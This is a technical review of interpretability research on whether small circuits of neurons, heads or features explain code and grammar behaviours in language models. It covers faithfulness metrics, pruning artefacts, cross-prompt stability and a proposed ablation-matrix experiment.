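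| Model and language | Shift from the circuit | Full gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, PHP | 1.250 | 1.758 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, C# | 0.612 | 1.488 | 41% |
| CodeLlama-7B, Rust | 0.066 | 1.511 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, PHP | 0.049 | 1.623 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, C# | 0.023 | 1.625 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, C# | 0.018 | 1.828 | 1% |

Four of the six circuits recover less than 5% of the gap. The search procedure allows this because it stops once a circuit reaches 90% of the effect of its starting candidates, even if those candidates had little effect. Only the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B circuit is large enough to make the model prefer the other language on average.

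Most of the extracted circuits consist of MLP layers, and they are at very different depths in different models. Finding a circuit for Rust in one model therefore gives little guidance about where to look for one in another model.

### English grammar in about 200 neurons

None of these studies found a circuit of individual neurons in a dense code model. The best evidence that such circuits can be small comes from work on English. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

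They measured each circuit in two ways. Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. Faithfulness keeps the circuit and fixes every other neuron at its mean:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with all neurons ablated) / (m of the full model − m with all neurons ablated)

Completeness is calculated with the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with all neurons ablated, 4.8 with only the circuit and 1.2 without it. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95, and completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient and completeness tests whether it is necessary, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

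About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200, or 0.04% of the model's 458,752 hidden MLP units, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Arora and colleagues selected the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs, so the small circuit isn't just a result of fitting the test sentences.

Two choices made the circuits this small. The first was to use hidden MLP units instead of the coordinates of the MLP output, which shrank the circuits by a factor of about 100. Arora and colleagues suggest this happens because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual units. The output coordinates are mixtures of those units, and nothing similar makes features line up with them.

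Wilam's surveys of *CSP-Atlas* and the ablations in Qwen, discussed earlier, used output coordinates. If code behaves like English agreement, a construct that seems to need hundreds of output coordinates could depend on far fewer hidden neurons. The weak ablation results for `for` and `try` therefore count less against compact neuron circuits than they would if Wilam had ablated hidden neurons.

The second choice was a better gradient estimate, called RelP. It treats some nonlinear parts of the model, such as the weights that attention heads give to each token, as constants when computing gradients. It also corrects for double counting where the MLP multiplies two numbers. For example, the product of 3 and 4 is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. RelP halves these gradients so that the total is 12. It needs one backward pass, whereas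 the integrated gradients in the comparison needed ten.

With both changes, circuits of plain neurons were as small as equally faithful circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Gemma models.

The circuits are compact in a limited sense. The nodes in this comparison are MLP neurons, so all the attention heads keep working. The score also compares only two forms of one verb, so the neurons don't have to represent that a verb comes next. An equivalent circuit for `[3, 4` and `(3, 4` might carry the type of bracket but not the concept of a list.

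The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, while Gao and colleagues' string circuit has nine edges. A list of 200 neurons may be enough to control a dense model's choice of verb, but a diagram of how they work together would be unreadable.

Arora and colleagues report no tasks that involve code. Besides agreement, they traced how the model names state capitals, adds numbers, finds antonyms in several languages and models its user. They checked RelP on a separate benchmark of name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They don't report whether ablating the agreement neurons damages other abilities, so the result supports the claim that these neurons are necessary and sufficient for agreement, but not that they are specific to it.

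### Neurons or learned features

Researchers disagree about whether neurons are the right units for circuits. Many prefer learned features because individual neurons mix concepts. Besides sparse autoencoders, they use transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a similar list of features.

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers adopted learned features before testing neurons fairly, since earlier comparisons often used MLP outputs. Features also reconstruct the model's activity imperfectly, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. This error can matter for code, since the probes that Vasson and colleagues trained on variable roles did worse on reconstructed activity than on the original. A single concept may be split across several features. Researchers following a model through training may have to train new features at each stage, whereas the neurons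 are always available.

But a circuit can be small even if its neurons mix concepts. Two hundred neurons could control agreement while each also helps with dozens of other tasks. In Arora and colleagues' own example, some neurons don't clearly match the concept they are grouped under. For the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

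Some neurons in the same study did have clear effects, though. Scaling one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions. Of six groups of neurons, five changed the model's top answer when scaled separately, each in the direction its label predicted. Scaling neurons can evidently be a useful way to change a model's output even when their descriptions are imprecise.

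Learned features haven't produced small, selective circuits for code either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features that detect incorrect programs well, with an F1 score of 0.821 out of 1. Steering the model with features fixed 4.04% of programs but corrupted 14.66%, so features can be useful for detecting errors without being safe for correcting them.

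*CodeCircuit* (2026) uses transcoder features to judge whether code from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model is correct. It builds a separate graph for each prompt, with up to 8,192 features in each. Graphs of that size may contain useful information about errors, but they aren't evidence that a few features carry the concept of correct code.

Studies of neurons can also overstate compactness. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) describes a highly sparse circuit for detecting security flaws, based partly on 20 neurons in layer 7 that are more active on vulnerable code. Their higher activity doesn't show that the model needs them. The published graph has 405 nodes but only 150 edges. Since 150 edges can touch at most 300 nodes, at least 105 nodes have no connections.

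The disagreement may partly depend on how the units will be used. A set of neurons with high faithfulness may be enough to predict the effect of an intervention, even if each neuron also has other functions. Disabling a model's handling of loops without harming its handling of imports also requires units that are specific to loops, and comparing circuit sizes can't show whether neurons or features are specific. None of the code studies above compares neurons and features on the same construct.

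### How few concepts the circuits cover

The main results use different units and tests, so their sizes don't form a ranking.

| Study | Concept | Model | Unit | Circuit size | Test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Janiak | next argument in a docstring | 4-layer attention-only model | attention head | 8 | works with other heads patched, at 64% of the advantage over chance |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | value of a Boolean expression | CodeLlama-13B | edge between heads and MLP layers | 1,041 or 1,464 | works with other edges patched, within 3 points of full accuracy |
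| Rai and colleagues | number of closing parentheses | CodeLlama-7B | attention head | 1 | favours the right token when read alone |
| Wu and colleagues | value of a variable | 12-layer model trained on this task | direction in the residual stream | 10 for numbers, 26 for names | swapping changes the answer as expected in 92% and 87% of cases |
| Kumar and colleagues | preference for Rust, C# or PHP | five base code models | attention head or MLP layer | up to 40 | beats random sets in 6 of 15 settings |
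| Arora and colleagues | subject-verb agreement in English | Llama 3.1 8B | hidden MLP neuron | 100 to 200 | nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness |

Kumar and colleagues cover three programming languages, and each of the other code studies covers one behaviour. None of these studies extracts a circuit for a `for` loop, an `import` statement or exception handling. Wilam surveyed 43 Python constructs, but the resulting sets include no connections, and most had no causal test.

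Researchers also tend to choose behaviours that favour compact circuits. Heimersheim and Janiak scanned code for cases where a four-layer model did much better than a three-layer one and chose the clearest example. Brackets and chains of assignments are similarly attractive because they have short answers and are easy to vary one token at a time. Finding compact circuits in such cases is weak evidence about constructs like `try`, whose effects can extend over many lines and are rarely captured by a single next-token prediction.

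## Whether an extracted circuit is the one the model uses

A circuit can give the right answer when everything else is ablated, even if the intact model reaches that answer another way. This risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the smallest set of components that achieves a low loss, as Gao and colleagues did when they pruned their Python models. Such a search keeps whatever works after the ablation, which may be a mechanism the ablation created.

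### How ablation can create a mechanism

In this invented example, a model predicts either `in` or `:` in a `for` or `while` loop. Four nodes contribute to a score, with positive values favouring `in` and negative values favouring `:`. Ablating a node sets its contribution to its average, 0.

| Node | `for` loop | `while` loop |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 |
| B | −3 | +3 |
| C | +2 | −2 |
| D | +2 | −2 |

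A and B always cancel, so the intact model's answer depends on C and D, and the score in a `for` loop is +4. But a search for the smallest set that scores at least 3 will keep only A. Ablating B leaves A's contribution uncancelled, which makes up for the loss of C and D.

Ablating the circuit in the intact model wouldn't expose the mistake. Ablating A alone lowers the score from 4 to 1, so A looks necessary. Ablating A and B together leaves the score at 4, which shows that the model can do without A's signal, but a researcher who had found only A would have no reason to test that pair. A real network has thousands of nodes, so a search could find far more misleading combinations.

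Normalisation can also make a circuit look better than it is. Before a transformer scores the next token, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the full model's vector has 1 unit in the direction that favours the right token and 10 units in other directions. Its length is √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05, so dividing by the length leaves about 0.10 in the useful direction. A circuit that keeps half of the useful part and a tenth of the rest has a vector of length 1.12, so dividing by the length leaves about 0.45 in the useful direction, roughly 4.5 times the full model's value.

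### A replication with English stories

Drori looked for such effects in the 2026 replication of weight-sparse pruning, published on the forum LessWrong. The models were trained on simple English stories, and none of the three tasks involves code. In the first, the model completes a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The second adds another person, and in the third, the model must produce a question mark or a full stop. The results are therefore evidence about the pruning method, and only indirectly about the Python circuits.

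Gao and colleagues' main finding mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. No model had learned to do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

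The nonsense circuit only had to connect the model's existing representation of gender to the wrong words. Even so, a circuit of a few dozen nodes can perform a task that the intact model doesn't, so a circuit's size is hard to interpret without a nonsense task for comparison. The difference between 10 and 30 nodes is some evidence that the real circuit reflects something in the model, and Drori calls it somewhat reassuring.

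Inspecting the circuits gave more direct evidence that a pruned circuit can use a different mechanism from the original model's. In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the person's name. The pruned pronoun circuit keeps this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. It still works because the remaining value nodes are active on names and almost inactive on other tokens, so averaging over the whole sentence gives roughly the same result as attending to the name.

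Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. One was positive on men's names in the original model but negative on women's names in the pruned model. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. A researcher who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would have described the original model wrongly.

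The clearest failure came from the task with two people. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". Every training prompt paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different pronouns when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed-gender pairs and 81% of same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied on the opposite of the second person's gender.

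Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs the circuit met the loss target of 0.15, which Gao and colleagues also used. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, as the second rule predicts. They had low loss on the training prompts but relied on a mechanism that the model evidently didn't use. The random seed alone determined which kind of circuit emerged.

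To test the effect of normalisation, Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the intact model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so the pruned models had been benefiting from the extra amplification. But fixing the factors didn't reliably produce the right mechanism. Circuits from the larger model generalised better to same-gender prompts, but those from the smaller model generalised worse.

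### How far the criticism reaches

Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm. The results don't show that training with sparse weights is a mistake, or that sparse models lack small circuits. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, building it into the pruning, and checking whether sparse models still do better.

Drori's replication also used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation throughout, and this difference may have made the failures worse. Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the simple pronoun task took around 100 nodes. The failures therefore don't necessarily apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, but they are a good reason to run the same checks on the Python ones.

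Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is not a perfect measure of faithfulness, but they argue that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. This is plausible for an ablation chosen at random. But a pruning algorithm tries many ablations and keeps the ones that help, so even rare exceptions can end up in the final circuit. Node A in the invented example would pass their other safeguard, which is to ablate the circuit and check that the task fails.

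Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others proposed in 2022, is a stricter test with two conditions. First, if two values of a node are equivalent under the explanation, swapping them shouldn't change the model's behaviour. In the string circuit, for example, coordinate 460 is supposed to carry only the type of quotation mark, so using its value from any other double-quoted string should make no difference. Second, a node that is irrelevant under the explanation should be able to take its value from any text in the training distribution without changing the behaviour. Mean ablation tests this second condition only weakly, because it tries a single value.

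Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet either condition. In a test related to the first, they forced every node to take one of two values, and the circuits often still worked, but not on every task. In early experiments, they found the second condition much harder to satisfy than the mean ablation criterion.

One commenter on Drori's post, who works on breaking models down into simpler parameter components, suggested ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. In the invented example, if the circuit is A, the adversary can ablate C and D but leave B on, which drops the score to 0, so the circuit fails. If the circuit is C and D, the worst the adversary can do is ablate A and leave B on, and the score of +1 still favours the right answer.

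An unrestricted adversary could break a genuine circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts, so the commenter's group requires it to use one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. The commenter also suspected that cancellation might affect recent circuits of individual neurons, but had not checked. Arora and colleagues' circuits for English agreement could be tested with the same kind of adversary, because these researchers also ablate everything outside a small set of neurons. Their method is less able to exploit cancellation than pruning is, because it ranks neurons by estimated effect instead of training a mask to lower the loss.

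Drori expected attribution graphs to be more faithful for a similar reason. These are per-prompt circuits, typically built from the learned features of transcoders. But a method can be unfaithful even if it doesn't optimise the final circuit's loss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a small Boolean model whose true computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write directly to several later layers, replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. This reproduced the model's output but left out the intermediate steps. A program's nested structure might well require such steps, so the error could matter for code.

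### When one task has several mechanisms

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may describe only some of a model's behaviour on a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box.

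In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit extracted from addition prompts had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a fully ablated one. A circuit extracted from entity-binding prompts scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A third circuit, extracted from an equal mixture of both kinds of prompts, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. The third circuit contained two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its high faithfulness alone.

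They then looked for the same problem within single tasks, using 32 variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For each of 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether the circuit from one variant also worked on the other.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| both circuits worked on both variants | 43 |
| only one circuit worked on the other variant | 86 |
| neither circuit worked on the other variant | 7 |

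Fewer than a third of the circuit pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap predicted these failures poorly, with a median of 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred and 0.54 for pairs where both did.

The 86 one-way results are ambiguous, because one variant may need a larger version of the other's mechanism. Only the seven complete failures are strong evidence for different mechanisms. No variant of addition or of repeated-sequence completion failed completely, so different prompts don't always need different circuits.

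Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method estimates how much each edge matters on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar patterns, and extracts a circuit from each cluster. In all seven of the hardest cases, the clusters largely separated the two variants. The resulting circuits divided the prompts clearly in four cases, compared with two with random grouping. On the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping, so the method works best where the difference is already large.

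Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured how a model's circuit changes between subtasks without choosing a cut-off for which edges belong to it. For each subtask, Sun ranked every edge by its effect on performance and then compared the rankings. The main experiment divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. In Gemma 2 2B, subtasks whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher formed about five families.

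The count of five families depends heavily on that threshold. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks belong to one family, and at thresholds near 1 each forms its own family. But the split corresponds to a difference in performance. Problems with the longer number first and problems with the longer number second fell into different families, and swapping the order could change accuracy by more than 20%. A model with a single general method for addition should be about equally accurate in either order.

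Sun's second experiment is closer to code. It tested how phi-1.5, a general model, evaluates Boolean expressions, some of which are also valid Python. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only `not` and a truth value doesn't change the expression's value, but it reduced the model's performance by 40% and significantly changed which edges mattered. A researcher who extracted a circuit for `not` from expressions without parentheses might therefore miss how the model handles `not` with them.

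The unit of analysis also affects how consistent a circuit is across examples. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani extracted varied from example to example, but they were specific to their task. Ablating a task's recurring neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' recurring neurons did. Circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers were more consistent but less task-specific. A median of 88.6% of each example's circuit recurred in at least half the examples, largely because the same MLP layers appeared in every task.

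Using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons didn't resolve this tension. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. So perhaps neither neurons nor features can form a small, specific and stable circuit for a concept, at least on the tasks that Li and Subramani tried.

### Changes of method, data and score

Different extraction methods can also produce different circuits for the same model and task. Li and Subramani used two gradient-based methods, RelP and EAP-IG (attribution patching with integrated gradients). At the component level, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In this experiment, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

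Smaller decisions about method can matter just as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a test on a task where the model must produce a number larger than a number in the prompt. With the same model and task, combining the edge scores by their median instead of their sum, and changing the type of ablation, produced an almost entirely new circuit, whose overlap with a typical one was only 0.086.

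EAP-IG circuits change even when the new prompts come from the same distribution. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a variant called CEAP, whose circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. The experiments covered four general models and three tasks, none of them in code. The study kept prompt templates separate because different templates activated distinct circuits, so the gains in stability apply within a template.

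Circuit extraction can be much more stable, but the best figure comes from image recognition. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), 40 runs with different random seeds produced circuits with a mean overlap of 0.973 across 100 image classes. High stability rules out errors from random variation in the search, but a method that always made the same mistake would also score close to 1.

The faithfulness score can be unreliable when the gap between the full model's performance and a baseline is small, because the score divides by that gap. The baseline is often the full model's performance on an altered prompt without the crucial information. In one example from *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), the full model scored −0.04 on a multiple-choice question and −0.16 on the altered version, while the circuit scored 0.10. Dividing by the gap of 0.12 gives a faithfulness of more than 2, although the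 circuit behaves quite differently from the model. The paper's replacement score penalises deviations in either direction and gives this circuit 0.

Wu and Barez look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They found that a circuit extracted from a paraphrase can reproduce the answer when the circuit from the original wording can't, so they extract several candidates and keep the best. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of performance on average. This is encouraging evidence that circuits can be small, but picking the best candidate is again a search that could favour accidental mechanisms. A nonsense control would show how much of the 60% comes from the selection.

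### Searching for components that work together

Backup components can cause a different error by making an important component look dispensable. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. Patching the primary heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. When the researchers held selected later components at their original values to stop them from compensating, the primary heads correctly showed the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

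Vaidyanathan and colleagues' search method, JuntaLearner, tests sets of heads instead of single ones. It draws random sets, measures how much patching each set reduces performance on the task, and increasingly picks heads that appeared in sets that caused large drops. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink. They scored the resulting circuits for necessity, faithfulness and specificity. The specificity score is the performance drop on the target task minus the average drop on other tasks. The table gives averages over 15 combinations of model and task, with more weight on small circuits.

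| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The first row overstates the method's performance because it uses the best setting for each score separately. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats patching the heads one at a time. Part of its advantage in the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, is speed. On the slowest task, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching. Holding later components fixed during training improved specificity in Qwen3 but lowered all three scores in the other two models.

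The specificity results may be the most useful part of the study. In Qwen3, EAP-IG matched the best methods on necessity for four of five tasks, but its specificity was negative on three, meaning that patching those circuits damaged other tasks more, on average, than the intended one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make circuits depend less on how a researcher words the prompts. They take 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and average the gradients over the paraphrases so that the effects of wording partly cancel. They then use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions that the averaged gradients share, and rank heads and MLP weights by how much they contribute to those directions. The method needs no altered prompts, which removes one of the choices that can change a circuit.

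The tests covered twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On the name-completion task, where earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads by hand, all of the method's top ten heads were among the 26. EAP-IG, an established method that needs more input, did equally well. Agreement with the known heads doesn't measure whether the new method's circuits stay the same when the wording changes.

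### Which checks the code studies have faced

None of this work on consistency tests a code-trained model on code. Studies of code use only some of the same checks, and don't always apply them to complete circuits.

| Check | Result in code |
|---|---|
| nonsense task as a control | not reported |
| random or adversarial ablation outside the circuit | not reported |
| causal scrubbing | Gao and colleagues: not fully met |
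| predicting new errors in the intact model | Gao and colleagues: passed for brackets |
| change of prompt format | Bhaskar and colleagues: partly passed |
| change of circuit size | Kumar and colleagues: passed in 1 of 15 settings |
| change of selection method | Yin and colleagues: failed for language neurons |
| new sample of prompts | Wilam: median overlap of 84% for construct neurons |
| new random seed for pruning | not reported |

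The bracket circuit has the best evidence against Drori's objection. Its averaging mechanism implies that the intact model should fail on long nested lists and be misled by a bracket in a comment, and the model did both. These failures would be unlikely if pruning had invented the mechanism. The string circuit has weaker support of the same kind, because the coordinate that carries the quote type behaves as expected on ordinary code, a check that Drori's question classifier failed. The circuit for variable types has no comparable test.

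The single-weight tests in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* involve no pruning that could have created the roles they find. But they don't show how the weights combine into a circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained their masks to reproduce the full model's output, so their search could not find a circuit for a task the model can't do. It could still have found a circuit that produces the same output in a different way from the model. Their Boolean circuits did moderately well when the prompt format changed. The circuit found with instruction prompts was about 15 points less accurate than the full model on prompts with worked examples, and the circuit found with worked examples was about 6 points less accurate than the full model on instruction prompts. Both did better than guessing, but the first would probably count as a failed transfer by the standard of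 Rai and colleagues.

Models also appear to use more than one mechanism for several code tasks. Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring model could match argument names or count lines, and the variable-binding model of Wu, Geiger and Millière used a shortcut when the answer was on the first line. Rai and colleagues cite the 2025 work on closing parentheses as another case. These findings came from close studies of single behaviours. An automated search over many constructs would return one circuit for each, even if the model used several mechanisms.

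The missing seed comparison would be fairly easy to make, because Gao and colleagues already ran the pruning 256 times for each model and task, with varying settings, before working with the smallest circuits. If the other successful runs kept the same nodes for closing a string, that would be evidence against an accident like the one Drori observed. If they kept different nodes, the nine-edge circuit would be one of several sufficient sets, and a researcher would need further tests in the intact model to decide which one the model uses.

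## How to test compact circuits across many concepts

Yin and colleagues ablated the neurons for each programming language and measured the harm to the model's performance on every other language. None of the researchers discussed so far has done this for constructs, so a compact set found for one construct could be typical or an exception. Researchers studying English grammar and factual knowledge have compared up to 67 concepts at once, and their work already provides most of the methods needed to find out which it is.

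### Choosing the constructs and the prompts

Before recording any activity, the researcher should fix the list of constructs and write down what will exclude one, such as poor predictions by the intact model. Python's grammar makes it easy to list constructs, and Wilam took 43 node types from it. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a simple exclusion rule to 25 factual relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's father, and kept the 12 with more than 300 facts each.

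The concepts tested should include close relatives, such as `for` and `while` loops, or lists and tuples. If the concepts are all unrelated, almost any set of neurons will look specific to one of them.

Checker prompts, which contain a keyword but not its construct, rule out only one alternative explanation. Four kinds of prompt do better.

| | Contains the word `for` | Doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
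| Contains a loop | `for item in items:` | `while items:` |
| Contains no loop | `label = "for sale"` | `label = "on sale"` |

A neuron that detects the keyword responds to both prompts in the left column. A neuron that detects loops responds to both in the top row, and only a neuron that detects `for` loops specifically responds to the top-left prompt alone. All four prompts should end in the same neutral line so that their last tokens match.

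An ablation test also needs a token for the model to predict. The colon after `for item in items` is a poor choice on its own, because `while`, `if` and `def` headers also end in a colon. A safer test averages over several consequences of the `for` loop, including the word `in` and the indentation of the next line.

### Locating on one half, testing on the other

The researcher finds each construct's neurons on half of the prompts and ablates them on the other half. The halves should use different templates, variable names and surrounding code. With a random split, a set of neurons that responds to patterns specific to the script that generated the prompts would do well on both halves.

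Liu and colleagues took this precaution with facts in two Llama 2 models. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their average output separated prompts about that relation from prompts about others, and selected the top 3,000. They then tested the set on 50 facts about people, companies or places that hadn't appeared in the first step. A drop in accuracy on those facts can't come from neurons that store particular names. (Their neurons are the outputs of all three matrices in each MLP layer, so they include both hidden values and output coordinates. The 3,000 are 0.36% of the total in the 7-billion-parameter model.)

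Locating the neurons separately on each half also shows whether the search is reproducible. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports this check for 67 English grammatical phenomena, using residual stream coordinates as units. The top 1% of units from the two halves overlapped by 63 to 95% across phenomena. When the researchers randomly labeled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%. But ablating more reproducible sets didn't reduce performance on their phenomena significantly more, so the causal test is still necessary.

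### The ablation matrix

The main result of the experiment is a table with one row for each set and one column for each construct. Its entries are

D[i, j] = average of (log p before ablation − log p after ablating set i)

where p is the probability of the right token and the average runs over the test prompts for construct j. D[i, j] is therefore the harm to construct j from ablating the set for construct i. A harm of 0.30, in natural logarithms, multiplies a typical probability by e^−0.30, or 0.74.

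In this invented example, the sets for `for` and `while` both look specific until the researcher compares them with each other.

| Set ablated | Harm to `for` | Harm to `while` | Harm to `import` | Average contrast | Nearest-concept contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| `while` | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| `import` | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.22 |

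The average contrast is the harm to a set's own construct minus the mean harm to the others. For the `for` set, this is 0.30 − (0.28 + 0.02)/2 = 0.15, which looks reasonably specific. The nearest-concept contrast subtracts only the largest harm to another construct, which gives 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02 and shows that the set carries loops in general rather than `for` in particular. Adding more unrelated constructs would raise the average contrast without making the set more specific.

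Negative entries can inflate the average contrast too. Liu and colleagues found that ablating the neurons for one relation sometimes improved the model's answers about another. In the smaller model, ablating the neurons for 5 of the 11 other relations raised accuracy on people's mothers. Such an improvement raises the average contrast, even if the ablation badly damages a third relation.

Closely related concepts were hard to separate in their experiment as well. The sets for a person's father and mother shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and ablating the father set reduced accuracy on mothers. These two relations also shared many of their subjects, so the overlap may partly reflect the people rather than the relation. The harm can also be mostly one-way. Ablating the neurons for which sport a person plays greatly reduced accuracy on questions about the person's position, but ablating the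 position neurons did not have a comparably large effect on questions about the sport.

When Li and Subramani compared a task's own circuit with the circuits of other tasks, they worked down a column instead of along a row. Comparing within a column avoids the problem that some constructs are more fragile than others, but a set that does more damage in general will still look better. Comparing within a row has the opposite weakness. For any two constructs, a researcher can remove both effects by calculating

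D[i, i] + D[j, j] − D[i, j] − D[j, i]

If each harm were just the sum of the set's general strength and the construct's fragility, the result would be zero. In the invented example, it is 0.04 for the pair `for` and `while`, and 0.51 for the pair `for` and `import`.

When two sets overlap, the researcher can also split them into shared neurons and neurons unique to one set, as Li and Subramani did with circuits of whole components. If disabling the shared neurons causes all the damage and disabling the `for`-only neurons causes none, the researcher has found loop neurons but none specific to `for`.

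Ablating the neurons for several concepts together can't show whether each concept depends on its own set. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for hidden MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B that help to predict verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs. They found 5,228, or 1.1% of the total, and switched them all off together. This changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when they ablated the same number of random neurons in each layer. The rate ranged from 22.3% for nouns to 59.2% for adjectives. These neurons clearly matter for the choice of category, but the experiment can't show whether ablating the adjective neurons alone would leave verb prediction intact.

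### Measuring harm that accuracy can't detect

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows why D should use log-probabilities rather than accuracy. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of questions correctly on a simple copying task and 0% on an arithmetic task. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and when it is near 100%, the model may lose a lot of confidence and still get every answer right. The log-probability of the right answer can still change in both cases. Accuracy is near 100% on many code prompts, because a competent model is almost certain of tokens such as the colon after a loop header.

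Because log-probabilities respond more to a disturbance when the token is uncertain, the prompts for different constructs should start from similar probabilities.

Huang also found an error in existing code for ablating attention heads. The code zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output, where the contributions of all the heads have already mixed. The resulting effects were nearly uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Researchers make much the same mistake if they zero a coordinate of the MLP output, thinking it is a hidden neuron.

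### Controls that match the set

Random sets of the same size are a weak control if the selected neurons are concentrated in a few layers, since ablating some layers does more damage than ablating others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ablated 2,672 neurons in a small Pythia model and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets, each with as many neurons in each layer as the selected set.

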